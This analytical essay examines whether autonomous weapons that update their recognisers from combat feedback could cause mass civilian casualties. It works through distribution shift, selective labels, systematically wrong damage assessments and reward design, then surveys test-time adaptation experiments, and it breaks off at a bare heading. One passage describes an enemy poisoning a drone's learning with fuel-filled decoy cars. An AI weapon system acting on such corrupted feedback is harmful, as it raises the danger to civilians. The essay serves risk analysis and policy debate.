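# Weapons That Learn from Their Own Errors in Combat, and the Risk of Mass Casualties

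## What it means for a weapon to learn, and what is known to exist

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun that protects ships at close range, the US Navy's Aegis combat system, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system and Harpy-type loitering munitions, which circle over an area and dive on radars. Under defined conditions, each can fire without a person pulling the trigger for every shot.

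The older systems mostly follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes them as typically "rule-based and non-adaptive", and reports that a growing number of deployed weapons now use machine learning, including uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines. In machine learning, engineers supply examples and a program derives the rule from them. Deep learning does this with large neural networks, and has made it practical to identify a truck or a tank in a camera image. It also produces errors that nobody wrote in and are hard to foresee. These errors raise concerns about whether such a weapon could correct an error while it operates, whether anyone could call off the attack in the meantime, and how many people could die if neither happens and hundreds of copies share the fault.

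According to Outlook India, the International Committee of the Red Cross counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select targets and apply force to them without human intervention after activation. Its sensors detect features such as heat, shape or speed, and its software compares them with a target profile, the set of features it treats as a target. A UN group of governmental experts used similar wording in its draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), and added that a weapon still qualifies if an operator has set the target criteria beforehand. Neither definition requires a capacity to learn, though China has argued in the UN talks for including a capacity to evolve. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who activates the weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

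A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. The Israeli military describes its own data tools this way, with analysts identifying the targets, authorised officers approving them and commanders deciding whether to strike. Some weapons are harder to classify. Ukraine's defence ministry has presented an interceptor drone whose operator picks out an incoming attack drone and orders the engagement (one attack on one selected target), which the interceptor then completes by itself. Outlook India does not treat it as equivalent to a weapon that chooses its own target, because a person chose the target.

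### How a recogniser takes a bus for a truck

In a hypothetical case, a small drone carries a camera, an onboard computer and several explosive charges that it can drop. Its crew has sent it along a road behind the front, with military trucks as the target profile. A dull green bus comes down the road with luggage under a tarpaulin on its roof, and the drone attacks it.

The recogniser in such a drone is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns the pixels of an image into a few numbers. The adjustable quantities in that chain are its parameters. At the start of training they are more or less random and so is the output. Engineers then feed in images that people have labelled "military truck", "tank", "car" and so on, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters, a little at a time, to shrink the gap between the network's output and the labels. One such adjustment has the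 form

θ′ = θ − η∇L

where θ stands for all the parameters, L measures the error on the labelled images, ∇L gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The training material for weapons increasingly comes from real combat: Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported that the company Enabled Intelligence would train drone models on 500,000 hours of video from the war in Ukraine.

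In flight, the arithmetic runs in one direction only, from the camera image to a category and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, for each object. The crew or the manufacturer has set a threshold for attack. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the bus scores 0.91 as a military truck (the figures are invented). The score is above the threshold, so the drone attacks.

A score of 0.91 could mean that the drone would be right 91 times out of 100 only if engineers had checked its scores against true identities in conditions like those on this road. If the training images contained plenty of trucks under tarpaulins but no buses with roof luggage, the bus may resemble those trucks more than anything else in the images, and the score can be high even though the drone is wrong. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the training data and the data a model receives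 in use. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability* notes that this kind of training assumes comprehensive and representative data, and that this assumption rarely holds in real defence settings.

Raising the threshold to 0.95 would have saved this bus. It would also have stopped the drone from attacking every real truck that scores 0.90, and the network would still rate the bus as a truck. Changing the threshold therefore trades one kind of error for another without the recogniser learning anything.

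### Three ways to learn from the bus

A fixed model is a trained model whose parameters stay the same while it is in use. If a second, identical bus appears in identical light, the network returns 0.91 again, both in this drone and in every other drone that carries the same file. Repeating the error is a drawback, but because the model doesn't change, testers can measure it before deployment and their results will still describe the model in use.

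When a weapon is retrained between missions, people correct its model by collecting footage from earlier flights, training a new version and installing it before the next mission. Ultralytics (2026), the company behind the widely used YOLO image recognisers, describes this process at Scaleout, a Swedish firm that builds training software for drones and other devices in the field. The drones record footage, and a nearby ground station selects the most useful frames for an operator to label. The station then retrains the recogniser on its own hardware and sends the drones the new version, a file of around 10 MB. Ultralytics says this takes hours, down from weeks.

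An adversary can force the other side to update its software quickly. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* recounts a scenario from a symposium in which the enemy lays tyres on its tanks, the other side's sensors no longer recognise them, and the tanks stay safe until a software update arrives. Mistaking a bus for a military truck is the opposite error. It is harder to correct because someone must first discover that the burnt vehicle was a bus, whereas soldiers facing unrecognised tanks soon notice the problem. If nobody discovers the mistake, the image may enter the next training set with the label "military truck", making the new version worse than the old one.

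In learning during a mission, also known as online or real-time learning, the drone's own computer adjusts θ while the drone is operating. Between the first bus and the second, the score might fall from 0.91 to 0.40, and the second bus would pass unharmed. The score might instead rise to 0.97 if the software counts any hit followed by a fire as a success. The outcome depends on where the correct label comes from when no person is there to supply it. Learning during a mission also removes the advantage of the fixed model. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that certification of an adaptive weapon may lose its certainty once the weapon meets conditions its testers never tried.

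The first two arrangements overlap in practice. A recogniser that people retrain every week is still a fixed model during each flight, so it will treat the second bus the same way as the first until the crew installs the next version.

### Adaptation that changes no parameters

Much of what manufacturers and journalists present as learning involves no change to the weapon's parameters. A drone can change its route, follow a moving vehicle, recover a target it lost behind trees and switch to another target while using the same parameters it had at take-off.

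VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* recounts a Ukrainian Bumblebee drone's attack on a warehouse near the village of Borysivka, where Russian jamming had already brought down two ordinary drones. The pilot locked the Bumblebee onto the building and handed control to its software. Near the ground the drone lost its link, but the software kept the warehouse in the frame, corrected heading and speed, and flew the drone into the wall. A person chose the target, and a fixed program followed it. Military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that such systems generally work by comparing camera images with examples that people loaded earlier and moving the control surfaces accordingly. Older missiles do a simpler version of this, according to OxPol, Oxford University's politics blog. They fly to an area and scan it for a match to one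 stored picture of the target.

Planning in real time looks even more like learning, though it does not require a model's parameters to change. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a trial in California by the start-up Scout AI. A model with more than 100 billion parameters received a command and divided the mission among models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and drones. One drone destroyed an unarmed truck. The company's chief executive spoke of "adaptive autonomy". The retraining that Jacobs mentions took place before the test, when engineers adapted general-purpose models for military work. The models produced new plans during the mission, but nothing in the account suggests that their parameters changed.

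In principle, a tester could check whether the recogniser has learned by showing it the same picture of the bus before take-off and after landing. If the score is the same, the recogniser has not learned, however well the drone flew. Some tracking programs are a borderline case, because they update a stored image of their target from frame to frame, which is a very small kind of learning. But that image serves to follow one object and normally disappears when tracking ends, and it does not change what the weapon will identify as a truck on later flights.

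### From one wrong score to many deaths

If a weapon mistakes a bus for a target, learning from the error, even when it works, comes too late for the passengers. They could be saved by an abort, which ends an attack after launch and before impact. An abort needs no change to the model. An operator can press a button on seeing children at the windows, or a rule in the software can break off the attack if the score drops below the threshold on approach. Federico Borsari, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), lists an abort option among the ways people keep control of today's air-defence systems, cruise missiles and loitering munitions.

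A situation is controllable if people had the time, information and means to prevent the harm. If a drone selects a bus twenty seconds before releasing a charge, an operator with live video, a working link and only that drone to watch is in a controllable situation. If she has thirty drones to watch, she probably is not, even if she has a button that would stop the attack. The situation was also controllable an hour earlier if her commander knew that the road carried civilian traffic and that jamming would cut the link, and could have held the drones back. It becomes controllable again when the first report of a burnt bus comes in and other drones of the same type are still waiting to launch.

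There is no agreed threshold for mass casualties. The term here means dozens or more deaths from one misjudged operation or from one repeated fault. A small drone with a small charge would rarely kill that many people in one attack, unless the bus is full or fuel is stored nearby, so for weapons of this size the route to mass casualties runs mostly through repetition. The feared chain has four steps:

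1. The recogniser gives a civilian object a high score as a military one, and the weapon selects it.
2. No correction follows, because the model is fixed or because nobody has found out what the weapon hit. Or a wrong correction follows, and the next bus scores higher than the last.
3. No abort stops the attack. The link is down, the operator has no time or believes the score, or the weapon's own abort rule relies on the same faulty recogniser.
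4. The error repeats, in later attacks by the same drone or in other drones with the same software.

Mass production makes the last step more likely than it would be with soldiers. Corvinák points out that people with the same training still behave differently in the same situation, while weapons from one production line have nearly identical hardware and software. All four steps can happen with a fixed model that doesn't learn. Learning during a mission could stop the sequence at the second step or make that step worse.

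### What is publicly known to exist

For ten years, published statements have reported no weapons learning in combat. An OxPol article first published on 27 February 2016 reported no evidence that anyone was deploying such weapons. Borsari, in a CEPA article that cites a conversation from October 2023, found no evidence of "self-learning" fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield. He explained that the Harpy cannot alter its own rules and attacks only emitters within an area and frequency range that a person has chosen. In 2026, Areej wrote in Homeland Security Newswire about a report that ten Ukrainian drones had attacked on their own after losing their link, and about the July strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. She said that neither was a case of military AI adapting to battlefield data.

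The strongest claim to the contrary comes from a vendor, Scaleout. Its brochure *Sovereign Edge AI Software* (2026) states that a drone that loses its signal mid-mission "continues learning", and that its updates merge with those of the other devices once it reconnects. In this method, called federated learning, each device trains on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters, which a central program combines into a shared model. Taken literally, the claim describes learning during a mission. This may be technically feasible, since the recogniser that Scaleout uses most is small, and the company offers its training software for Nvidia's Jetson computers, the product line that investigators found in the wreck at Zaporizhzhia.

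But the brochure contains no test of the claim and does not link it to a weapon. The field trials it mentions concern ground stations. According to the account Ultralytics published a month later, retraining also happens on the ground, with a person labelling the frames, because a drone's computer can run a finished model but retraining one takes far more computing power.

Scaleout's software has also flown on an armed drone. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a test in Sweden in January 2026, in which a BAE Systems drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the limits of the mission, and a pilot stood by with a continuous connection. Scaleout's web page *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* advertises that winter's demonstration as one in which drones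 could "learn and operate" in the Arctic, but the functions it lists are telling target types apart, ranking them and adjusting the flight path. A fixed model can do all of that, and TechRadar reports no learning in flight, so the test provides decent evidence of an autonomous weapon but little evidence that it learns.

Press coverage has overstated the facts. Despite its headline, Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* describes a partnership between Scaleout and a French maker of artificial training images, whose combined product is meant to train and update recognisers near the front. Other sources are more cautious. Thomas (2026) writes in *Synthetic and federated training* that militaries are increasingly considering real-time learning on the battlefield. DAIS's *Federated Learning in a Resource Constrained Networked Environment*, an earlier defence research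 demonstration, stated that its method would "potentially" allow retraining on devices in the field.

The public record documents autonomous weapons and models retrained within hours between missions. The only public evidence of a weapon that changes its own parameters in mid-mission is one sentence from a vendor. It is unclear how much this lack of evidence proves, because armed forces publish little about any of these systems. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the department's review for autonomous systems. Learning in flight would also be hard to detect from outside. An investigator could find a chip and a recogniser in the wreckage, but would need the version the crew installed to show that the recogniser had changed since launch. Scaleout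 advertises a permanent record of every model version across a fleet, so if one of its drones has ever learned in mid-mission, the company should be able to show it with the entries from before and after the flight.

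## Theory: why a weapon struggles to learn from its own strikes

A weapon that learned in flight would follow the same cycle engineers use to retrain a model on the ground. The recogniser gives an object a score, which is its prediction, and the weapon strikes if the score is above the threshold. A camera or a person observes the outcome, and a person or program uses that observation to label the object "target" or "not a target". The training algorithm then adjusts the recogniser's parameters to reduce the loss, which measures the gap between the score and the label.

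For a single strike, the training formula given earlier becomes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(f(xₜ; θₜ), yₜ)

Here xₜ is the image of object t, and f is the network, which gives the green bus a score of 0.91. The label yₜ is 1 for a target and 0 for anything else. As before, the parameters θ move by a step of size η in the direction that reduces the loss L. The formula has no term for what the object really was, so if the label is wrong, the update makes the model worse.

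A common loss for yes-or-no questions is

L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

where p is the score. For a bus at 0.91 the loss is about 0.09 if the label is "target" and 2.41 if it is "not a target". Take a stripped-down network whose only parameter is its raw output, before conversion to a score between 0 and 1, and set η to 1. One correct label would move the bus from 0.91 to 0.80, and one false label would move it from 0.91 to 0.92. A single correction therefore outweighs about ten false confirmations at this score. As the score falls, though, each correction pushes less and each false confirmation pushes more. After many examples of the same kind, the score settles at the share of them that carry the label "target". If four out of five burnt buses enter the record as military trucks, buses end up at 0.80.

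### What anyone can see after a strike

In combat the label has to come from the aftermath, and a strike tends to destroy the evidence. The bus had windows and passengers before the attack, but afterwards it is a burning frame under smoke. A drone that explodes on impact also destroys its own camera and the computer that would have done the learning. Unless another drone is watching, only a weapon that survives, such as the drone with several charges, could learn from its own strike. Software can easily detect a fire, but a fire doesn't show whether the weapon hit a truck or a bus, since both burn.

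Battle damage assessment is the military term for finding out what a strike hit and with what effect. Assessments made from the air often miss civilian deaths. The Intercept (2020) cited an unpublished Pentagon study of Afghanistan in which, in 90% of the cases analysed, the first aerial assessments had missed civilian casualties that ground forces later found. The figure is second-hand and covers only cases in which ground investigations found casualties, so it does not measure how often air strikes harm civilians. But it does suggest that the first aerial assessment would rarely supply the right label after a strike that harmed civilians.

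These mistakes are systematic. *Drone Strike Casualty Estimates*, an analysis of the US drone campaign in Pakistan that draws on data from Afghanistan, explains that forces who mistake civilians for combatants before a strike report them as dead combatants afterward. It describes Afghans killed while digging drainage ditches because they seemed to be planting bombs, and others killed because their farm tools looked like weapons. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), by the US Joint Staff's Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis division, reports that this kind of misidentification was the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and that damage tended to be harder to assess after air strikes than after other attacks.

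This is about the worst kind of noise for a learning system. The labels err in the same direction as the recogniser did, so they mark its mistakes as correct. Random label errors would partly cancel out over many examples.

Correct labels sometimes arrive, but late. On 5 July 2008, US aircraft struck people walking to a wedding in Deh Bala district. A military spokesman denied any civilian harm, and the record changed only after locals found and identified the bodies. An inquiry then confirmed dozens of civilian casualties. After the air strikes in Farah province on 4 May 2009, investigators took eleven days to confirm dozens of civilian casualties, and on the day they did, the commandant of the US Marine Corps was still blaming the Taliban. A force that can retrain a recogniser in hours would have installed several new versions by then, all trained with the wrong label.

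Many wrong labels are never corrected. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis notes that reliable figures on civilian casualties in Afghanistan began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010) relied on data whose quality ranged from "robust" to "nonexistent". RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes a case in which officials could not read a damage assessment because it was on a classified network they could not access. The New York Times reviewed Pentagon files on the air war against Islamic State and found that the military had dismissed many allegations of civilian deaths with little evaluation. *Mistakes in War* (2024) lists over-reliance on inadequate video among the faults of US casualty investigations. Even the formal method US forces use to estimate collateral damage before a strike had never been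 compared with real outcomes, according to a 2018 study quoted by Defense Daily.

All of this evidence comes from American air campaigns, largely against enemies without uniforms. A front with as many camera drones as Ukraine's produces far more footage of what happened after a hit, and that footage may be enough to judge a strike on a tank. But to prove that a burnt bus was full of civilians, somebody usually has to go and examine the wreck or talk to the relatives.

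### The objects that nobody attacked

A drone that flies past a car without attacking it gets no feedback at all, whether it was right or wrong. Statisticians know this as the selective-labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank, which finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) puts the problem in a formula:

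Y = Y* if D = 1
Y = missing if D = 0

Y* is the true category, D is the decision (1 for "act"), and Y is the recorded category. A bank at least learns the true category of everyone who got a loan. In combat, Y may differ from Y* even when D = 1, because after a strike Y is only what somebody concluded from the aftermath.

A branch of learning theory called apple tasting deals with this one-sided feedback. The learner sorts apples and can tell whether one is bad only by biting into it. In *Apple Tasting* (2023), the learner receives the true label only after predicting 1. A problem is learnable if the number of mistakes M grows more slowly than the number of objects T, so that M/T shrinks towards zero. For instance, if M equalled the square root of T, the learner would make 10 mistakes on the first 100 objects and 100 on the first 10,000, so the error rate would fall from 10% to 1%.

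So one-sided feedback alone does not rule out learning. But the theory assumes that every bite reveals the truth, which a strike doesn't. The simpler "realizable" setting also assumes that some available rule would classify every object correctly. No rule can do that if a militia's pick-up and a farmer's look the same from above. The harder "agnostic" setting drops this assumption and compares the learner with the best available rule, however bad that rule is. Neither setting limits early mistakes. A hundred wrong bites in 10,000 apples would count as a success in the theory, but a weapon that burnt a hundred buses by mistake would not be a success. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that may choose which object to judge next, which might let it start with the clear cases, but a drone over a road has to judge vehicles in the order they appear.

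The usual remedy is to test some of the rejects. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) does this with an older algorithm, STAP, which picks them at random. Nobody could let a weapon strike random cars to find out what they were, but a second drone with a better camera, or a person with the footage, could check a random sample of the objects the weapon passed over. This would use battery life and attention, but it would produce labels for objects the weapon did not strike.

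The other option is statistical correction, but the weapon's attack threshold limits what it can do. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that analysts can recover what they need from selective labels under two assumptions. The first is that, among objects with the same recorded features, chance determines which labels are missing. This fails if an operator spared a bus because of something she heard on the radio that isn't in the drone's file. The second, called overlap, is that every kind of object had some real chance of getting a label. If a weapon never attacks objects below a threshold of 0.80, those objects have no chance of getting one, so its strikes contain no information about them and reweighting the data can't add any. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert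 consistency*, likewise argue that the standard corrections often fail on selective labels even when all the relevant features are recorded.

One proposal is to fill in the missing labels with experts' judgement where experts agree. If experienced analysts nearly always leave a certain kind of vehicle alone, their decision can serve as its label. A follow-up, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), tested the idea in simulations modelled on a child maltreatment hotline, where an outcome is visible only if staff take up the case. When labels were available only for selected cases, every method lost accuracy except the one that predicted the human decision. The method that combined outcomes with expert consistency still performed best, except in its known failure mode. A weapon using this method would learn restraint from people who declined to strike,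 which requires that people still make those decisions and that the software records them.

### An enemy who supplies the examples

In war, unlike in apple tasting, some of the objects being classified belong to an opponent who cares how they are classified. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes a battlefield on which each side keeps adjusting to the other, which makes the environment hard to predict. This is a reason to want a weapon that learns, since a fixed recogniser can't adjust when the enemy changes how its tanks look by laying tyres on them. Spam filters face a similar opponent and cope by adapting constantly.

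But an opponent can also influence what an adaptive system learns. In a passage on cyber defence, Feldman and colleagues write that a more adaptable classifier is more open to manipulation. If a drone's software treats a large fire as proof of a successful strike, an enemy could fill scrap cars with fuel and leave them beside the road. Each time the drone struck one, the software would record a hit and raise its score for ordinary cars. The drone would waste its charges, and people who drive such cars would be in more danger.

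*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) shows that an adversary who knows a learner's deterministic procedure can play through the whole game in advance and see how each example would change the learner. In practice, an enemy would need to capture a drone, extract its software, and have a rough idea of what the drone had seen. Unlike the attacker, the enemy would generally know what was under the tarpaulin. Random choices inside the learning algorithm would make such a simulation less exact, but would also make the weapon harder for its owners to predict.

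### A thousand objects

Suppose one or more drones running the same model observe 1,000 objects, of which 50 are military targets. They attack 90% of the targets and 5% of everything else. That gives 45 correct strikes and about 47 wrong ones (5% of 950). Although a 5% error rate sounds low, it produces more wrong strikes than correct ones because there are 19 civilian objects for every target.

Now suppose that every struck object counts as a target unless somebody shows otherwise, and that this happens for one wrong strike in five. About 9 of the 47 wrong strikes are then labeled "not a target". The other 38 join the 45 real targets in a set of 83 "confirmed" examples, of which 46% are false. The model appears to have been correct in 83 of 92 strikes, or 90%, when the true share is 49%. A commander who judged the model by this record would have no reason to withdraw it.

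The labelling rule in this example has a reported precedent. *Drone Strike Casualty Estimates* repeats a 2012 press report that the US government counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. Just Security's review of Larry Lewis's study of the same campaign cautions that it was never clear how accurate that report was, and that the White House eventually disavowed it. In Afghanistan, the US military did at first count misidentified civilians as enemy, and corrected this in a later review.

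When engineers or the drone itself train the next version on these examples, the score it gives buses depends on how well the network can tell them from trucks. Assume for simplicity that all the wrong strikes hit buses with luggage on the roof. If the network can separate buses from trucks perfectly, the score for buses settles at the share of bus examples labeled "target", about 0.80. That is right at the threshold from the earlier example, although the correct score would be near zero. If the network cannot separate them at all, the scores for both settle at 0.90, the apparent success rate, and the attacks continue because the record seems to support them.

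Targets are also overrepresented in the training set. They make up 5% of objects on the road but 90% of the labelled examples, because the roughly 900 objects that the weapon rightly left alone produced no labels. A network trained only on these examples could keep its loss fairly low by giving every object a score of 0.90. Engineers prevent this by mixing in older images of civilian vehicles, which also reduces catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during new training. A drone that learned by itself would have to store those images on board.

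The errors can spread to objects the weapon has never struck. The first version did not attack a minibus that scored 0.75. But the same parameters score every object, so training that keeps bus scores high may also lift the minibus above 0.80. Suppose the second version attacks 92% of targets and 8% of other objects (again, invented figures). Over the next 1,000 objects, it makes 46 correct strikes and 76 wrong ones. Under the same labelling rule, 61 of its 107 "confirmed" examples are false, or 57%, so the third version trains on worse data than the second did.

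The extent of this depends mostly on the share of wrong strikes that somebody discovers. In the table, the first version's strikes stay the same and only that share changes. The last column assumes the network can tell buses from trucks.

| Wrong strikes that somebody disproves | False examples among the "confirmed" | Score at which buses settle |
|---|---|---|
| none | 47 of 92 (51%) | 1.00 |
| 10% | 43 of 88 (49%) | 0.90 |
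| 20% | 38 of 83 (46%) | 0.80 |
| 50% | 24 of 69 (35%) | 0.50 |
| 90% | 5 of 50 (10%) | 0.10 |

The 10% row is the closest to the Pentagon study of first aerial assessments, although that study covered incidents that harmed civilians, not specifically mistaken targets.

The outcome changes if every struck object counts as civilian unless somebody proves otherwise. If people can prove half of the real hits, buses fall to zero but trucks fall to 0.50, and the weapon stops attacking either. The errors then harm the mission instead of civilians. Just Security makes a related point about casualty statistics. The law requires an attacker to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian, but an analyst who counts every unknown casualty as a civilian will overestimate civilian casualties. For training, the cleanest rule is to discard the doubtful cases. About 22 proven trucks and 9 proven buses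 would remain, a third of the strikes, with nearly all the labels right. That set would lean towards objects whose wrecks are easy to identify, but it would push buses down and trucks up.

### What the system is rewarded for

Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of labels. The reward is a number that scores each action, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to collect as much of it as possible. Feldman and colleagues point to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which played 29 million games against itself in about 40 days of training. Go is well suited to this method because the rules determine a winner in every game. A weapon makes far fewer strikes, and no authoritative source reports the result of each one.

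The choice of reward decides what the system learns to do. If it earns 1 for every destroyed object, the best policy is to destroy as many objects as it has charges for. If it earns 1 for every destroyed target and 0 for anything else, a wrong strike costs nothing, so it still pays to attack at the slightest chance of a target. Scarce ammunition would make the system choosier, but only to save charges for better prospects. Restraint requires a penalty. With a penalty of c for each wrong strike and a probability p that the object is a target, the expected reward for attacking is

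p − (1 − p)c

and it is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). A penalty of 4 corresponds to a threshold of 0.80, and a penalty of 19 to 0.95. Any threshold for attack therefore contains a judgement of how bad a wrong strike is compared with a missed target.

The penalty works only if somebody discovers the error. With a penalty of 4 and the labelling rule from the example, under which four in five wrong strikes are recorded as successes, the average reward for striking a bus is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. The designers wanted the system to attack only when a target was at least 80% likely to be valid, but it receives no net penalty for attacking buses. To restore the 0.80 threshold, they would have to raise the penalty to 24, which they could calculate only if they knew what share of errors went undiscovered.

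This scheme also gives zero reward for holding fire, whether the object was a school bus or a rocket launcher. Rewarding the system for sparing the bus would require a label identifying it as a bus, and objects that nobody attacked have no labels.

Armed forces face the same choice when they measure their own results. CNA (2014), a US research organisation, proposed that the government assess its counterterrorism strikes with separate measures for mission success and for civilian casualties. One possible measure of success was the number of combatants killed per strike, though CNA cautioned that attrition was not the main goal. That number would be a dangerous reward for a learning weapon, because every civilian recorded as a combatant would raise it. CNA also wanted analysts to count the proposed targets that forces had not struck, and to separate those they lacked intelligence on from those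 they spared out of concern for civilians. Such a record comes closer to a reward for restraint than any count of hits.

### What a fixed model cannot do

A fixed model is not necessarily safe either. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) imagines drones that pass every test, including tests with typical local dress, and then kill several civilians because a traditional clothing pattern, seen from one angle, triggers a false identification. Several platoons report similar incidents over a month. The first death may have been impossible to foresee, but the later ones happened because the model stayed the same and the reports did not reach the people who could have acted on them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives a broader example of distribution shift, in which a recogniser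 trained on vehicles in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

In the example of the thousand objects, a fixed model that met similar traffic for ten days would make about 475 wrong strikes. If correct labels halved the error rate each day, the total would be about 95. If bad labels added one percentage point to the error rate each day, it would be about 900. These rates are assumptions, but they show that good feedback could prevent most of the deaths a fixed model would cause, while bad feedback could nearly double them.

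There is evidence that feedback from past strikes can save civilians, though it comes from people rather than neural networks. According to CNA, commanders in Afghanistan issued orders in 2007 and 2008 to reduce civilian casualties, with negligible effect. The orders stated the aim but did not address the causes of earlier incidents. A 2009 order worked better, mainly because commanders insisted on it. The largest improvement came in 2010, when a new order included lessons from past incidents. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that the whole effort did not appear to reduce effectiveness or troop safety.

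One detail in CNA's account closely resembles distribution shift. US doctrine and equipment for stopping suspicious vehicles and people reflected experience in Bosnia and suited one cause of civilian deaths, but most of the incidents in Afghanistan had a different cause. Investigations of the failures revealed the mismatch, and casualties fell after the guidance changed. This correction took years and came through inquiries and revised orders. Its nearest equivalent in software is retraining between missions, so it lends little support to learning in mid-mission.

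### When learning lowers the error

The first condition follows from the table. If the network can distinguish the civilian object from the target, the score for the civilian object settles at the share of wrong strikes that nobody identifies as errors. This score falls below the threshold only if the share that somebody does identify is greater than 1 minus the threshold, which means more than 20% for a threshold of 0.80 and more than 5% for 0.95. Even these small shares may not be reached, because the condition applies to each kind of object separately, and some kinds may have no identified errors at all, for instance in a village that no investigator can reach. Scores also settle only after many strikes, since each strike supplies one example. If the sensor cannot distinguish a farmer's pick-up from a militia's, even perfect labels only produce a compromise score for both.

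The labels must also fit the place where the weapon goes next. In *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* (2016), the lawyer Scherer describes an imaginary weapon that learned in the Caucasus which features mark a house as a sniper's nest. An officer then deploys it in Sana'a, where it fires on a house with those features and kills ten civilians. Soldiers on the spot knew that glare from a glass building made the house a poor position for a sniper. The weapon's labels from the Caucasus may all have been correct there. Similarly, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* notes that tuning a model on one narrow setting can make it fit that setting but perform worse in others, including some that its original training covered.

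A label that arrives after eleven days helps only if the enemy and the traffic still look the same. Someone also has to test the new version before it selects targets, using images whose true categories are certain and that were not used in the update. Without that test, nobody can tell whether the update made the weapon better or worse, since the weapon's own record looks good either way. Kwik accepts that learning after deployment can be valuable against an adaptive enemy, but warns that it becomes hard to anticipate when and how the model will change. Scherer adds that, once each unit learns from its own history, an officer who knows the type of weapon would still need to know what that particular unit had learned.

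Retraining between missions can at least partly meet these conditions, because people can wait for reports from the ground, discard doubtful strikes, check a sample of the objects that the drones left alone, and test the result. If they skip those steps, the update will spread the errors in the worked example to every drone that receives it. Learning during a mission is much less able to meet the conditions, because the drone has only its own sensors, which record a few seconds of smoke, and nobody can test the new version.

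A drone would learn better during a mission if its labels came from somewhere other than its own strikes. An operator who aborts an attack on a bus because she sees children at the windows provides a correct label before anyone dies, and the drone could apply it to the next bus. Designers could also let the software lower target scores in flight but never raise them. False confirmations then could not make the drone more likely to attack, and the main risk would be that an enemy taught it to ignore real targets. Both ideas depend on a person or a reliable rule intervening after the drone selects a target and before it strikes.

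## Laboratory experiments on models that keep learning after release

Some image recognisers can learn during use without feedback from strikes. In test-time adaptation, the software adjusts a trained network using the unlabelled images it is processing. This is the closest laboratory equivalent of learning during a mission. It also avoids the selective-labels problem, because the network can learn from every object in view, including those the weapon does not strike. Most of the experiments use civilian photographs, and a few use simulated aerial images or radar images of military vehicles.

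### How a network adapts without labels

The simplest method changes only the network's normalisation. At many points, a typical network subtracts an average from the numbers passing through it and divides the result by their spread. It normally takes both values from the training images. Fog or a dusty lens shifts the numbers, and the software can cancel much of that shift by recomputing both values from the latest batch of images. The learned parameters stay the same, but a picture's score now depends on the other pictures in its batch, so the same picture of a bus could score 0.91 in one batch and 0.70 in another.

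A method called Tent also changes parameters. It reduces the entropy of the network's output, which for a yes-or-no question is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

where p is the score. Entropy is highest at a score of 0.50 and approaches zero as the score nears 0 or 1, so each step makes the network more confident in the answer it already gives. The green bus at 0.91 has an entropy of 0.30. At 0.97 it would be 0.13, so for this image Tent pushes the score the wrong way. The method can still help overall because all images share the same parameters. If most answers in a batch are right, the changes that sharpen them may also correct some of the doubtful ones.

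*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) compared both methods with an unchanged network on small photographs from ten categories. The photographs had 15 kinds of degradation, such as blur, noise and snow, at five strengths, for a total of 75 conditions with 10,000 images each. On average, Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and new averages alone by 12.2. At the strongest degradation, Tent raised accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4%, removing more than half of the errors.

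About nine tenths of Tent's gain could therefore be achieved without changing any learned parameter. This part would be safer for a weapon, because the averages are recalculated for each batch and mistakes cannot build up in them.

Each method also did worse than the unchanged network in six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mostly slight changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the unchanged network was already right at least 90% of the time. A drone might therefore lose accuracy by adapting on a clear day.

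### When adaptation goes on too long

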